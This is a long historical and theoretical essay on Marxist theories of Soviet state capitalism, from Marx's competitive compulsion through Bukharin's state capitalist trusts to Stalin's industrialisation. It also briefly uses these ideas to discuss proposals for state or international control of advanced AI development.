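# State-Capitalism Theories of the Soviet Union and Whether State Control Escapes Competitive Pressure

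## What competitive compulsion is, and why the Soviet Union tests it

According to Marxist theories of state capitalism, the Soviet economy stayed capitalist even though the state owned nearly all of it and ran it by plan. In the best-known version, *State Capitalism in Russia*, the Trotskyist Tony Cliff argued that military rivalry with the West forced Soviet planners to build up industry at the expense of consumption, much as a market forces a firm. An earlier basis for this argument came from the Bolshevik economist Nikolai Bukharin, who argued from 1915 that competition moves from firms to states.

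The dispute began among socialists, who disagreed about what the Soviet Union was and whether to defend it. Part of it also matters outside socialism. People who dislike what competition makes firms do often propose that the state take over, and whether that helps depends on whether the state has rivals of its own. Proposals to put the development of advanced AI under government control raise the same question.

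Competitive compulsion is pressure on an actor to do something it would not otherwise choose, because rivals that do it would defeat or replace an actor that does not. A firm is not under this compulsion if it expands because its owner loves expanding, or if it could stay the same size and lose nothing.

### Why a capitalist must accumulate

Karl Marx gives the classic account of competitive compulsion in *Capital Volume One*. A capitalist can consume his profit or put it into more and better means of production, which Marx calls accumulation. The owner alone decides how to divide the profit, but Marx argues that competition subjects him to "external coercive laws". He has to keep enlarging his capital just to preserve it, and he can enlarge it only by accumulating.

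An invented example shows the mechanism. Two firms, Ash and Birch, each make 1,000 pairs of boots a year and sell them at £10. Each pair costs £4 in leather and wear on machinery and £4 in wages, so each firm earns £2,000 a year. Birch's owner spends all of it. Ash's owner spends £500 a year, saves the rest, and after some years buys machinery that lets the same workers make 2,000 pairs. Ash's wage bill is still £4,000, so wages fall to £2 a pair and the total cost to £6. Ash has to cut its price to sell twice as many boots, but at £7.50 it earns £3,000 a year. Birch's boots still cost £8 to make, so at that price it loses 50p on every pair.

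Birch could cut wages by an eighth, which would stop the losses but leave its owner nothing to live on. It could close. Or it could borrow to buy the same machinery, and its owner could start living like Ash's. Suppose it borrows. With each firm now making 2,000 pairs a year, the price falls again, say to £7, and each firm earns £1 a pair, or £2,000 a year. That is what they earned at the start, but each now needs twice the leather and much more machinery to earn it. Whichever firm first saves enough for the next machine will set off another round.

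Marx's own example works the same way. A capitalist doubles a day's output from 12 articles to 24, the value of each falls from twelvepence to ninepence, and he sells at tenpence. His extra gain lasts until the new method becomes general, and his lower price drives his competitors to adopt it. Ash moved first for extra profit and could have waited, whereas Birch moved to survive. But Ash's owner also comes under compulsion once he has reason to think that Birch or a newcomer is about to buy the machine.

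Marx says that none of this depends on the "good or ill will" of the individual capitalist. His best evidence is in a footnote. In 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the existing practice but said that no agreement among manufacturers could stop it. The same footnote describes how mill owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten working time for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The wealthier owners used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small owners then urged their workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

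An employer who blames competition may be making an excuse, and two anecdotes do not establish a law. But they do illustrate a remedy. A rule that binds every rival at once removes the competitive penalty for restraint, provided that someone enforces it. After the Factory Act of 1833, manufacturers who obeyed the Act complained repeatedly to Parliament about competitors who broke it. The potters could petition Parliament, but rival states have no common legislature to petition.

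Marx traces the drive to accumulate to capital itself rather than to competition. Competition makes each capitalist feel laws that already belong to capital, and he warns that nobody can analyse it scientifically without first understanding "the inner nature of capital". He also observes that very different kinds of society reinvest part of their product and grow, but this growth counts as accumulation of capital only where the workers' tools and subsistence confront them as capital. Rivalry might therefore drive growth that is not accumulation of capital, and the rapid growth of Soviet industry does not by itself show whether the Soviet Union was capitalist.

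### Value and the two ratios

The argument over the Soviet Union also uses Marx's concept of value. The value of a good is the labour time society needs to produce it under average conditions, including the labour already in its materials. Ash profited because its boots took less labour than average to make, while the average still governed the price.

Workers spend part of the day producing the equivalent of their own wages. Marx calls this necessary labour. In the remaining hours they perform surplus labour, which produces surplus value for the employer. Marx writes *s* for surplus value, *v* for the capital spent on wages, and *c* for the capital spent on machinery, buildings and materials.

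- The rate of exploitation, *s/v*, compares surplus value with wages. In a 12-hour day with ten hours of necessary labour and two of surplus labour, it is 2/10, or 20 per cent.
- The ratio of machinery and materials to wages, *c/v*, rises as production becomes more mechanised. Cliff treats a rise in it as practically the same thing as an improvement in technique.

If we simplify by treating the pounds in the bootmaking example as labour time, both firms begin with *s/v* at 50 per cent (£2,000 over £4,000) and *c/v* at 1. After Ash buys its machinery, its *s/v* is 75 per cent and its *c/v* is 2. When Cliff writes that world competition dictated these ratios to the Soviet government, he means that foreign rivals determined how much of their product Soviet workers got back and how much of the rest went into plant.

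The law of value is Marx's claim that competition among independent producers, rather than anyone's decision, regulates exchange and the division of labour. Cliff illustrates it with shoes. When shoes run short in a market economy, their price rises, profits in shoemaking rise with it, and capital and labour move into the trade until supply catches up. The law thus determines the terms on which goods exchange, how much of each good producers make, and what share of society's labour goes to each branch of industry. It also determines how that labour is divided between producer goods and consumer goods, and so sets the balance between accumulation and consumption without anyone deciding it.

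### The factory and the society around it

A factory owner plans how work is divided before it begins. In a boot factory, the worker who cuts the leather sells nothing to the worker who stitches it, because one owner has hired both and tells each what to do. Marx compares this with a cattle-breeder who sells hides to a tanner, who sells leather to a shoemaker. Independent producers like these recognise "no other authority but that of competition". Separate factories are also coordinated through the market, so they adjust only after prices have moved and somebody has already made too much or too little.

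Marx thought that under capitalism, disorder outside the factory and discipline inside it sustained each other. He also pointed out an inconsistency among the factory system's admirers. They praised planning inside the factory for raising productivity, but their worst charge against planning for society as a whole was that it would turn society into "one immense factory".

The Soviet Union came close to being a single factory in which one authority decided everything. But such a factory can still have outside competitors, and Cliff later based his argument on that possibility.

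### The Soviet institutions

After taking power in October 1917, the Bolsheviks nationalised the banks and large-scale industry. During the civil war they ran an emergency economy of requisitions that historians call war communism. When this failed, they adopted the New Economic Policy in 1921, under which peasants sold grain on a market and private traders operated legally while the state kept heavy industry, banking and foreign trade. The first five-year plan ended this policy in 1928. From then on, planners set output targets, allocated materials and decided on investment for nearly the whole economy; the main exceptions were artisans and the private plots of collective farmers. Factory discipline tightened at the same time. Budd, writing from Cliff's own political tradition in *A new era of state capitalism?*, notes that managers gained sole authority over their plants and that 68 per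 cent of workers were on piece rates by 1932.

The state also held a monopoly of foreign trade, so no foreign firm could undersell a Soviet one on Soviet soil. Foreign trade shrank even during a huge industrial expansion. In the official Soviet figures that Cliff reproduces, exports and imports together fell by two thirds between 1930 and 1937, to about a quarter of their 1913 level. Those figures are in current prices, and world prices collapsed during the Depression, so the physical volume of trade fell by less.

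These arrangements make the Soviet Union a test of whether state control escapes competitive pressure. No domestic competitor could bankrupt a Soviet boot factory, and no foreign one could reach its customers. If market competition were the only source of pressure to accumulate, Soviet planners should have been free to choose between making boots and building blast furnaces. If they were not free, the pressure came from another source. The test is imperfect because the country was poor and its rulers had their own reasons for wanting industry, but few other large economies have shut out commercial competition so thoroughly.

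### What "state capitalism" has meant

The label "state capitalism" has caused much confusion. Weber (2023), in *State Capitalism, Imperialism and China*, calls the concept amorphous and finds that both Marxists and free-market liberals have used it as a term of abuse. Its origin is also unclear. Weber credits Lenin and Bukharin with coining it, while *The many lives of state capitalism* (2019) traces its history to the end of the nineteenth century.

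Lenin used "state capitalism" almost as a term of praise. In *“Left-Wing” Childishness*, Lenin (1918) told party critics who feared that Soviet Russia was sliding into state capitalism that it would be "a step forward". He meant capitalist business supervised by a workers' state, and his examples included the grain monopoly and state-controlled traders. He saw state capitalism as one of five economic forms existing side by side in Russia, along with subsistence farming, small commodity production, private capitalism and socialism. His model was the planned organisation of wartime Germany, and he wrote that replacing the German state with a workers' state would complete the conditions for socialism. That spring his government negotiated with the steel magnate Meshchersky over a metallurgical trust in which, as Cliff recounts, the state and Meshchersky's group would each have held half the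 shares.

According to Cliff, Bukharin used "state capitalism" both for a war economy, in which the state directs private firms, and for an economy in which the state owns all the means of production. Cliff kept the term for full state ownership and called the war economy "state monopoly capitalism". His definition requires the owner to be a *capitalist* state, so he needed a separate argument to show that the Soviet state was capitalist.

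Journalists now use "state capitalism" in another sense. Budd cites the *Economist*, which warned in 2012 of the "rise of state capitalism" in emerging economies. Cosmonaut's *The Poverty of Terminology* (2026) collects definitions of the term. Bremmer defines it as a state using markets for its own political ends, while Musacchio and Lazzarini define it by state shareholdings, subsidised credit and corporate privileges. Such economies have many firms that compete with one another. In the debate about the Soviet Union, state capitalism means an economy that a state owns or runs and that, according to those who use the term, is still driven to accumulate.

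### Four claims

Cliff's theory combines four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

1. State ownership ends competition at home.
2. Rivalry between states takes its place.
3. That rivalry dictates how much the state accumulates.
4. The system is therefore capitalist.

Claim 1 would fail if ministries and factory managers continued to compete seriously for materials or labour despite the plan. Claim 2 holds only if a state has rivals that can do it serious harm, by war or other means.

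Claim 3 is much stronger than claim 2. A state can have dangerous enemies and still have wide latitude in how it prepares for them. Birch's owner sees his losses in the first year's accounts, but a government that builds too few tanks may not discover its mistake until a war, which may never come. In the meantime, its rulers can misjudge the threat or build steelworks because they admire them. A defender of claim 3 has to show that the rulers accumulated more than they would have without rivals, and that the amount had some relation to what the rivals were doing. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that rivalry rules out very low rates of accumulation but leaves the choice among higher rates open.

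Claim 4 depends partly on what "capitalism" means. A critic who thinks capitalism requires independent firms, production for profit and a real labour market can accept that foreign rivals drove the Soviet plan and still deny that the result was capitalism. Someone else might call the Soviet Union capitalist because its workers lived by wages, without appealing to foreign rivals.

Whether state control offers an escape from competitive pressure depends on claims 2 and 3. If both are true, nationalisation changes who is under compulsion but does not remove it. This would hold even if claim 4 were false, because a planner who has to match a rival's output of tanks is under the same pressure whatever the economy is called.

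## Bukharin: competition moves from firms to states, 1915 to 1925

Bukharin wrote *Imperialism and World Economy* in 1915, as a Bolshevik exile trying to explain the world war. The Russian military censor seized the manuscript, a raid on the party's printing plant in 1917 left it with pages missing, and the book came out only after the revolution. Bukharin starts from the idea that a national economy is part of the world economy in the same way that an enterprise is part of a national economy, so we should study the struggle between states as a case of competition. He thought the comparison was almost literally true by 1915, because the leading economies had begun to act as single enterprises.

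### How a country comes to act as a firm

Bukharin distinguishes two ways a business can grow. In concentration, it reinvests its own profit, as Ash's owner did when he saved up for machinery. In centralisation, existing capitals combine, as would have happened if Ash had bought Birch. Each process speeds up the other, because a big firm can more easily buy small ones, and a firm that has absorbed others has more profit to reinvest.

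Bukharin then follows both processes up to the level of the state. Until the last quarter of the nineteenth century, most competitors were individually owned firms whose rivals were mainly in their own country. Joint-stock companies, which pool the money of many owners, made much larger combinations possible. Some firms formed cartels, staying separate but agreeing on matters such as prices, while others formed trusts under one management. The number of competitors shrank, but competition between the remaining ones grew harder because each could put far more goods on the market.

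Eventually a single combination controlled a whole branch of industry, and competition within that branch stopped. Competition continued between branches, for example between steelmakers and the coal owners who supplied them. Mergers across branches then ended much of that rivalry, and the big banks tied the industries together through loans and shareholdings. Bukharin calls this merged capital of banks and industry "finance capital", following the Marxist economist Rudolf Hilferding.

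In Bukharin's account, the state is the last to join the combined enterprise, as both a large shareholder and the manager. Employers' organisations settle policy among themselves, parliament formally approves it, and the government acts for all of them. He calls the result a state capitalist trust, a national economy that has fused with its state and enters world competition as one firm. Competition inside the country falls to a minimum, "only to flare up in colossal proportions" on the world market.

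When states compete, a takeover means seizing another country. Bukharin saw Germany's occupation of Belgium, a fellow industrial country, as the equivalent of one boot factory absorbing another. Britain's seizure of Egypt, an agricultural country, was more like a boot factory buying a tannery.

### From price cuts to armies

Competitors use different tactics as they grow. Small firms undersell one another, which their owners afford by living on less, cutting wages or improving their methods. A trust that controls its home market can charge high prices there and use the extra profit to sell cheaply abroad, which is called dumping. It can also cut a rival off from raw materials, credit or customers. If it owns a railway, it can set the freight rates its rivals pay. Bukharin adds that some American trusts hired gangs to tear up railway track and blow up oil pipes.

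Governments control most of the means by which state capitalist trusts compete. Tariffs keep out foreign goods and hold home prices high enough to pay for dumping. Governments reserve orders for national firms, and when they arrange a foreign loan, they make the borrower buy from the lending country's industries. Bukharin called military strength "the last trump" in this struggle and thought it decided the terms of trade treaties even in peacetime, when nobody mentioned it.

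Bukharin's earlier book only hints at why national trusts would turn to force when they could simply make cheaper goods. *The Economics of the Transition Period* (Bukharin, 1920) explains why. Two bootmakers sell the same thing, so the cheaper one wins. A tanner and a bootmaker also compete, but over how much of the profit on a pair of boots each will get. A tanner who lowers his price gives up the profit he wanted, so he does better to withhold the leather. National trusts compete in both ways, because they sell the same goods as their rivals and also buy from them and sell to them. They also compete for places to invest, which low prices cannot win. Bukharin concluded that such rivals would end up fighting.

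Bukharin also noticed that arms races sustain themselves, because each state's military expansion prompts all the others to expand, just as one country's tariff increase leads to a general increase. He still insisted that economic conflict causes armaments and not the reverse, just as competition causes low prices. But a government facing a hostile army has to match it whatever the quarrel is about, so military pressure could outlast the trade rivalry that he thought caused it, or exist without it.

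### The war economies and "state socialism"

Bukharin drew much of his evidence from the war. By 1915 the warring governments were fixing prices, rationing bread and meat, and compelling factories to fill their orders. They were also setting up "mixed enterprises", partnerships between private firms and the state or a city. His best example was Germany, which the war had largely cut off from world trade and where even piano factories were making shells. The state had monopolies in bread, potatoes and nitrates, and the coal industry was becoming a cartel in which the government took part. The central bank, the Reichsbank, sold war loans to the public and financed the new state bodies, and Bukharin called it the "golden head" of the whole trust.

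The British minister David Lloyd George told an audience in Manchester in June 1915 that the government now had full power over every factory and machine. Bukharin also says that the British railways had become state property, but this is an overstatement. The government controlled the railways, but shareholders still owned the companies.

Bukharin gave two reasons why states were taking control of production. The first was that governments needed money for the war, which Karl Helfferich, who ran the German treasury, said was costing all sides 300 million marks a day. Bukharin expected governments to need new monopolies to pay for this, and he quoted a German banking journal that thought monopolies on alcohol, matches and electricity were close. The second reason was that a country could win a modern war only if its whole economy served the war effort. Industry had mobilised most easily where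 cartels were already strong, because the cartels put their own administration at the state's disposal. Bukharin predicted that rationing and export bans would end with the war, but that the state's control of production would keep growing.

Some German professors were delighted by this. Karl Ballod wrote of the rebirth of utopia. Edgar Jaffé thought the militarised economy differed from socialism mainly in spirit, since socialists aimed at happiness while in war the individual served the whole. Max Krahmann, who wrote about mining, saw Germany approaching a "nationally consolidated Socialism" that would reconcile the classes.

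Bukharin answered that they had given state capitalism the wrong name. The same class still owned the means of production, and it made little difference to a capitalist whether his income came from a syndicate or a state bank. Workers still worked for that class, and the country still produced for a market, above all the world market. Workers would be worse off. Even before the war, state employees had often lacked the right to strike, and a railway strike was treated almost as treason. As the state took over more industries, more workers would face the same restrictions, until they were like serfs who belonged to a factory instead of to the land.

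His answer contains two separate tests of whether an economy is still capitalist: which class controls production, and whether the economy still produces for a market where it has competitors. An economy could pass one test and fail the other, and Bukharin later discussed such cases.

Bukharin also had to explain why so many workers had supported their governments in 1914. He pointed out that skilled workers in a privileged firm can earn more when the firm does well, and cited Henry Ford's plants as an example of the loyalty this produced. He thought that workers in the great powers had a similar stake in their national trust, because profits from the colonies raised their wages. He expected the slaughter of the war to break that loyalty.

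### Kautsky's peaceful cartel

Karl Kautsky, the best-known theorist of German Social Democracy, believed that the great powers might form something like a cartel and stop fighting over the world, just as firms had ended much of the competition at home by agreeing or merging. He called this phase ultra-imperialism. According to Lenin's introduction to Bukharin's book, Kautsky wrote in April 1915 that such a phase was "thinkable" but that there was not enough evidence to say whether it would happen. Bukharin reports that Kautsky compared imperialism with the long working day. Pressure from workers had shortened the day without ending capitalism, and it might curb imperialism in the same way.

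Bukharin agreed that a world trust was conceivable and quoted Hilferding, who saw no economic limit to the growth of cartels. Bukharin's objections to the idea concerned how rivals bargain.

Bukharin argued that a cartel is stable only if its members are about equally strong. A country that produces more cheaply than the others expects to beat them, so it gains more by continuing to compete. He gave this as the reason Germany's main industries preferred to stay out of international agreements. A country with equal costs but a much larger army has the same reason to refuse. Equal strength today would not make an agreement stable either, because each side also calculates who will be stronger later. If all the states did sign, none could be sure that a rival was not secretly continuing its old policy. Even cartels within a single country often fell apart when market conditions changed.

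Pacifists argued that armaments cost more than they brought in. Bukharin answered that most of the people who paid for them did not share in the gains, since taxes fell mainly on workers.

Bukharin's point about unequal strength is weaker than he suggests. A strong member of an agreement can demand a larger share instead of fighting. It is much harder to set shares that members will still accept after the balance of strength changes, and to enforce them. The Blackburn mill owners had an easier task than the great powers, yet the richer owners still exploited their agreement. Proposals for a single international AI project face both problems.

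Bukharin was also too quick to dismiss pressure from below. He wrote that weak pressure would change nothing and that pressure strong enough to win would bring down capitalism, but such pressure had won a shorter working day without doing so. Kautsky's comparison fails instead because the great powers, unlike the Staffordshire potters, had no parliament over them.

Bukharin expected partial unions of states to intensify military rivalry. Even if all of Europe united, he wrote, the result would be "an unheard of rise of militarism", because Europe would then confront America and Asia. This prediction has held up better than his forecast of repeated wars among the capitalist powers. After 1945 the Western powers stopped fighting one another, as Kautsky had hoped, but most of them did so inside an alliance against the Soviet Union.

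One trust might still conquer all the rest. Bukharin and Lenin both thought that capitalism was moving in that direction, but that the wars along the way would cause a revolution before that happened.

### Two economies without rivals

Bukharin considered a world trust impossible in practice, but he described one in a footnote to his reply to the professors. If one gigantic state trust organised the entire world economy, the production of commodities, meaning goods made for exchange, would disappear. The result would be "capitalism no more", but even further from socialism, because one class would still have power over the other, and that power would be greater. Bukharin thought it would most resemble a slave economy without a slave market.

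The 1920 book helps to explain this short footnote. Inside one enterprise, nobody pays for what passes from one workshop to the next, and only what the enterprise sells to outsiders becomes a commodity. A national trust still has outsiders to sell to, but a world trust would have none, so the law of value would have nothing left to regulate. The comparison with slavery also makes sense, because workers would have no other employer to go to and their employer would also be their government. Cliff later applied this argument to a world ruled by Stalin's bureaucracy.

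The other thought experiment comes from a dispute about economic crises. The Polish-German Marxist Rosa Luxemburg had argued that a purely capitalist society could never sell all its surplus and so depended on buyers outside capitalism. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, replied that crises came from the lack of a plan. To show this, he imagined a country whose capitalists had all united in a single trust. They still exploited their workers, but they had a plan and no competitors.

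This economy can grow because the capitalists want more goods and new kinds of them, so the trust builds more plant. The workers' consumption also rises, within limits. However badly the workers live, there cannot be a general crisis of overproduction, because the plan fixes in advance what each industry and each class will receive. If the planners make too many machines, they store the surplus and correct the next plan. If they make too many consumer goods for the workers, they hand out the excess as "fodder" or destroy it. A surplus of luxuries is just as easy to handle. In a market economy, each of these mistakes would leave a firm with unsold goods, and the firm would then stop buying from others.

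But growth is slow, because the whole purpose of production is the capitalists' own consumption and there are few capitalists. Ordinary capitalism develops production much faster because firms compete, and it also pushes production past what people can afford to buy.

The boot firms show why the pressure weakens. Suppose Ash and Birch had merged before either bought a machine. Their joint owner would earn £4,000 a year on 2,000 pairs. With Ash's machine he could make the same number of boots with half the workers, cut his costs from £16,000 to £12,000 and earn £8,000. He might well accumulate for the extra profit, but he would no longer have to do so to survive. If he was content with £4,000, he could leave things as they were and nobody would undersell him.

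Bukharin thought an economy could grow without competition. His third imaginary society, a socialist one, also had no competitors, yet he expected it to add machinery faster than capitalism does. It would use machines wherever they saved work, while capitalist employers do without them where labour is cheap. The isolated trust grows slowly because it produces for a few people who are easily satisfied.

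Together, the cases of the world trust and the isolated trust imply that removing rivals weakens the drive to accumulate but leaves the rulers in control. State ownership without rivals would therefore escape competitive pressure, but workers would have little reason to welcome it.

The conclusion depends on Bukharin's assumption that rulers want to consume. Rulers who wanted monuments, or who thought a larger industrial workforce would keep them in power, might accumulate quickly even without a rival. Bukharin reminded his readers that these were "ideal types", not descriptions of real societies. The real trusts of 1915 had rivals, so their planners would have had to provide for an army that could face the enemy's as well as for the capitalists' consumption.

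### How complete the fusion was

The weakest part of the theory is its account of the national economy as a single firm. In 1915 Bukharin admitted that a real trust was "much more centralised and less anarchic" than a national economy. By 1920 he was writing that finance capital had eliminated the anarchy of production inside the large capitalist countries. His evidence does not support this. Most of it consists of emergency measures or monopolies that governments had only proposed, and private owners kept their shares in the mixed state and private enterprises. The United States took over its railways during the war and gave them back to the companies in 1920. Britain ended its control of the railways in 1921.

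Bukharin's claim that a national economy under one plan cannot have a crisis of overproduction also counts against him. The United States and Germany, two of his leading examples of the state capitalist trust, went through two of the deepest slumps of the period after 1929, so by his own reasoning neither was under one plan in 1929.

The merging was also probably not inevitable. A libertarian review, *Bukharin, "Imperialism and World Economy"*, grants that Bukharin understood the rise of cartels and monopolies but rejects his belief that market relations had to produce them. His own account gives some support to this objection, since the cartels he describes relied on tariffs to keep their domestic prices high, and governments can remove tariffs.

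Does consolidation at home always sharpen conflict abroad? Bukharin claimed that states were spending a growing share of their budgets on defence, and as evidence he printed figures for military spending as a percentage of all state spending.

| Country | 1873–1882 | 1907–1908 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Britain | 38.1 | 48.1 |
| France | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| Italy | 19.1 | 28.7 |
| Japan | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| United States | 33.5 | 56.9 |
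| Russia | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Germany | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| Austria-Hungary | 26.8 | 22.8 |

The military share of the budget rose by more than seven points in five countries, but it did not rise in Germany, Bukharin's model of an organised national economy. German military spending per head nearly doubled, but so did the rest of the budget. The figures are poor. Bukharin notes that the German and Austrian figures leave out extraordinary budgets and one-off grants, so the true German share may well have risen. The American figures leave out the civil spending of the individual states, which overstates the military share. Even so, the figures provide no evidence that the most consolidated countries armed the fastest.

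The history up to and including 1914 is also evidence that rivalry between states does not depend on consolidation at home. Great powers had fought each other long before trusts existed. Bukharin knew this, but he thought that economic competition between countries had been weak until then. In 1914 Russia went to war alongside countries he counted as state capitalist trusts, though he did not count Russia as one. This damages Bukharin's explanation of the war, but it does not support the hope that state ownership will end competitive pressure, because if states were rivals before they owned any industry, taking it over will not by itself end the rivalry.

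### What Bukharin said about Soviet ownership

In these arguments, Bukharin used "state capitalism" to describe the capitalist powers of the West. He did not apply the term to the Soviet state, and he objected when other Bolsheviks did. When Lenin called state capitalism a step forward for Soviet Russia, Bukharin (1918), in *Some Fundamental Concepts of Modern Economics*, replied that state capitalism under working-class rule was "an absurdity". He argued that nationalisation has opposite meanings depending on which class holds power. When Prussia made electricity a state monopoly, the capitalists only moved the business from their own trusts to their own state, whereas the Soviet government expropriated the capitalists when it took over the sugar industry.

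In 1918 Bukharin still thought that Soviet Russia could slide into state capitalism if the government left its factories to the capitalists who had organised the old trusts. He thought these capitalists would gain real control of the economy and sooner or later get rid of a workers' government that stood in their way. He worried about the old owners and did not consider that Soviet officials might become a ruling class themselves.

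*The Economics of the Transition Period* appeared in May 1920, when, according to *In Praise of War Communism*, the extreme policies of the civil war were nearing their height. Bukharin now defined state capitalism as the fusion of a capitalist state with capitalist trusts, so by this definition a workers' state could not be state capitalist. He called Soviet ownership the "dialectical negation" of state capitalism. It looked similar from outside, he argued, but production served the needs of society, and exploitation had become inconceivable.

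The argument is valid if workers really do rule, but Bukharin took that for granted, as a left-communist journal points out in *1920: Bukharin and the period of transition*. The journal adds that the world economy would put pressure on workers' living and working conditions even in a genuine workers' state. In 1915 Bukharin had himself told the German professors that state ownership left class rule and production for a world market in place. In 1920 he relied only on the change in the ruling class, although the Soviet Union still had capitalist neighbours.

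By the mid-1920s Bukharin was listing the conflict between the capitalist world and the Soviet Union among the major contradictions of the world economy. He described it as a threat to capitalism but did not say what it might force the Soviet government to do.

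## What drove Soviet industrialisation, 1927 to 1941

In December 1927 the Fifteenth Congress of the Soviet Communist Party issued directives for the first five-year plan. The first told planners to give most attention to the industries that would supply the armed forces and keep the economy stable in wartime, because a foreign attack was possible. Directives on growth, consumption and foreign trade followed. The economist Kontorovich (2013), in *The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization*, uses the first directive and Stalin's speeches to argue that the Soviet Union industrialised mainly to arm.

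If he is right, the plans may support claim 3, that rivalry between states determines how much a state accumulates, and Cliff later read them that way. But the leaders who presented the plan to the congress ranked its aims differently. Rykov (1928), the head of the government, told the delegates in *Directions for Drawing Up the Five Years’ Plan of National Economy* that the plan's basic idea was industrialisation as the main path to a socialist economy. He treated defence mostly as a cost that would strain the state's finances for the next year or two. Krzhizhanovsky (1928), who ran the State Planning Commission, listed three tasks in a companion report with the same title and put defence third, after rapid growth and the spread of socialist ownership. *Starting Positions*, from the introduction to the published plan, summarises the directives in one sentence that mentions industry, the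 villages and the struggle against capitalist elements, but not defence. Defence was certainly an official aim, but its place at the head of one list is weak evidence that it determined the other aims.

### Stalin's reasons for speed

By the autumn of 1928 the party's leaders disagreed about how fast to industrialise. Stalin (1928), in *Industrialisation of the country and the Right Deviation in the C.P.S.U.(B.)*, answered those who wanted to slow down. He conceded that the country could go more slowly in the abstract, but said that the capitalist countries around it had far better technology and kept improving it, and that a country without modern industry could not defend its independence. He compared the Soviet position to that of Peter the Great, who had built factories in a hurry to supply his army against stronger Western neighbours. He argued that Soviet industry could have grown more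 slowly if Germany and France had also had workers' governments.

Claim 3 requires almost exactly this comparison between the same country with and without rivals. But Stalin's imaginary case changes two things at once. Friendly governments in Germany and France would have removed a threat and, as he pointed out, supplied machines in return for food and raw materials. He also gave a reason to industrialise quickly that did not depend on foreign rivals. Most people were small peasants, and he thought that small farming would bring capitalism back unless industry provided the equipment for large farms. By his own account, he would have wanted to industrialise quickly even in a safer world, though less quickly than he did.

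The best-known statement of the case is Stalin's speech to industrial managers in February 1931, *The Tasks of Business Executives* (Stalin, 1931). He told them that "those who fall behind get beaten" and listed the Mongols, Turks, Swedes, Poles, British, French and Japanese who had beaten old Russia because it was backward. He said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten, or "we shall go under" ("we shall be crushed" in another official translation). The same reasoning led Birch's owner to borrow for a machine.

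Germany invaded ten years and four months later, so the speech now looks prophetic. Stalin also had the more immediate aim of frightening the managers into keeping their promise to raise output by 45 per cent in 1931. They had raised it by 25 per cent the year before, short of a target of 31 to 32 per cent. He also told them that they had an even higher duty to the workers of the world, who would support the revolution if they saw Soviet industry advancing quickly.

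In January 1933 Stalin (1933) said in *The Results of the First Five-Year Plan* that the country had spent 1,500 million roubles in foreign currency on equipment for heavy industry. With half of that, it could have imported cotton, hides and wool, and people would have had more clothes and shoes. But then, he argued, it would have had no tractor or car industry and no modern weapons, and would have been as defenceless as China, which Japan had invaded in 1931. He also blamed the shortfall in the plan on defence, saying that industry had reached 93.7 per cent of its target because some factories had stopped work for four months to convert to arms production.

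Stalin then announced that industry would grow by 13 to 14 per cent a year instead of 22, three weeks before Hitler became chancellor of Germany. He said the plan had given the country a modern technical base and adequate defences, and that managers needed time to master their new plants.

### Investment, consumption and arms

Stalin's output figures deserve suspicion because he was using them to advertise the plan. He claimed that industrial output in 1932 was 219 per cent of its 1928 level. The economist Grigorii Khanin later put industrial growth at 10.9 per cent a year from 1928 to 1941, which is far below Stalin's rate for the first plan but still very fast. Stalin also announced 1,650 million roubles of investment in industry for 1928–29, a quarter more than the year before, but this was planned spending, not a measure of what builders completed.

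The planners of 1927 expected consumption to rise too. According to Rykov, they intended to increase the output of mass-produced consumer goods by 70 per cent in five years, though officials at the Trade Commissariat calculated that satisfying demand would take an increase of 89 per cent. Instead the state forced the peasants into collective farms and took so much of their grain that millions died in the famine of 1932–33. By then Stalin was admitting that consumer goods were short. Kontorovich, citing the economist Gur Ofer, concludes that the first plan permanently lowered the share of national output that went to consumption.

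The best figures are for the armed forces. In *The Dictator and Defense*, the economic historian Harrison takes them from research he did with R. W. Davies after the Soviet archives opened. They are more reliable than the budgets published at the time, because the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had officials hide the true level of military spending for several years in the early 1930s. But any index of arms output is approximate, because the quality of weapons changed.

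| Year | Military spending (% of estimated wage incomes) | Arms purchases (1937 = 100) | Red Army regulars (thousands) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1926/27 | – | – | 586 |
| 1929 | 2.5 | – | – |
| 1930 | 2.5 | 12 | – |
| 1931 | 3.0 | 24 | 562 |
| 1932 | 5.3 | 51 | 638 |
| 1933 | 5.1 | 76 | 885 |
| 1934 | 5.0 | 77 | 940 |
| 1935 | 5.7 | 65 | 1,067 |
| 1936 | 8.6 | 97 | 1,300 |
| 1937 | 8.7 | 100 | 1,433 |
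| 1938 | 9.7 | 156 | 1,513 |
| 1939 | – | 240 | – |
| 1940 | 18.1 | 272 | 4,207 |

The spending column compares military outlays with wages, so it is not the defence burden, which compares them with national output.

Arms production roughly followed events abroad. It quadrupled between 1930 and 1932, while Japan was seizing Manchuria on the Soviet border, though the rise began before the invasion. It rose by another half in 1933, levelled off and dipped in 1935, and then quadrupled again by 1940 as Germany and Japan armed and went to war. Ellman (2022) reports in *Russia as a great power* that in 1940 the Soviet Union made 30 per cent more tanks and self-propelled guns than Germany, and 30 per cent more combat aircraft.

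The investment drive was well under way by 1930, when military spending was still low, and the army was slightly smaller in 1931 than it had been in 1926/27. The drive was also at its most frantic while the economies of the Soviet Union's rivals were shrinking. By Stalin's figures, American industry in 1932 produced 56 per cent of what it had in 1928, and German industry 55 per cent. This slump gave the Soviet Union less reason to hurry, although its rivals' idle steelworks could still make guns in a war. Soviet planners were trying to close a gap in the level of industry rather than match their rivals' current rate of accumulation, and what their rivals did in those years did not determine how quickly they had to close it.

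### The case for growth

Most Western economists explain industrialisation without much reference to war. In the version Kontorovich attacks, the government wanted economic growth and took its strategy from a debate among Soviet economists in the 1920s. Yevgeny Preobrazhensky, of the party's left wing, argued that growth would speed up only if the output of means of production rose faster than total output. Grigory Feldman, of the State Planning Commission, built a mathematical model in which the economy grows faster when a larger share of new investment goes to industries that make means of production. According to this account, Stalin defeated the left politically and then carried out its programme.

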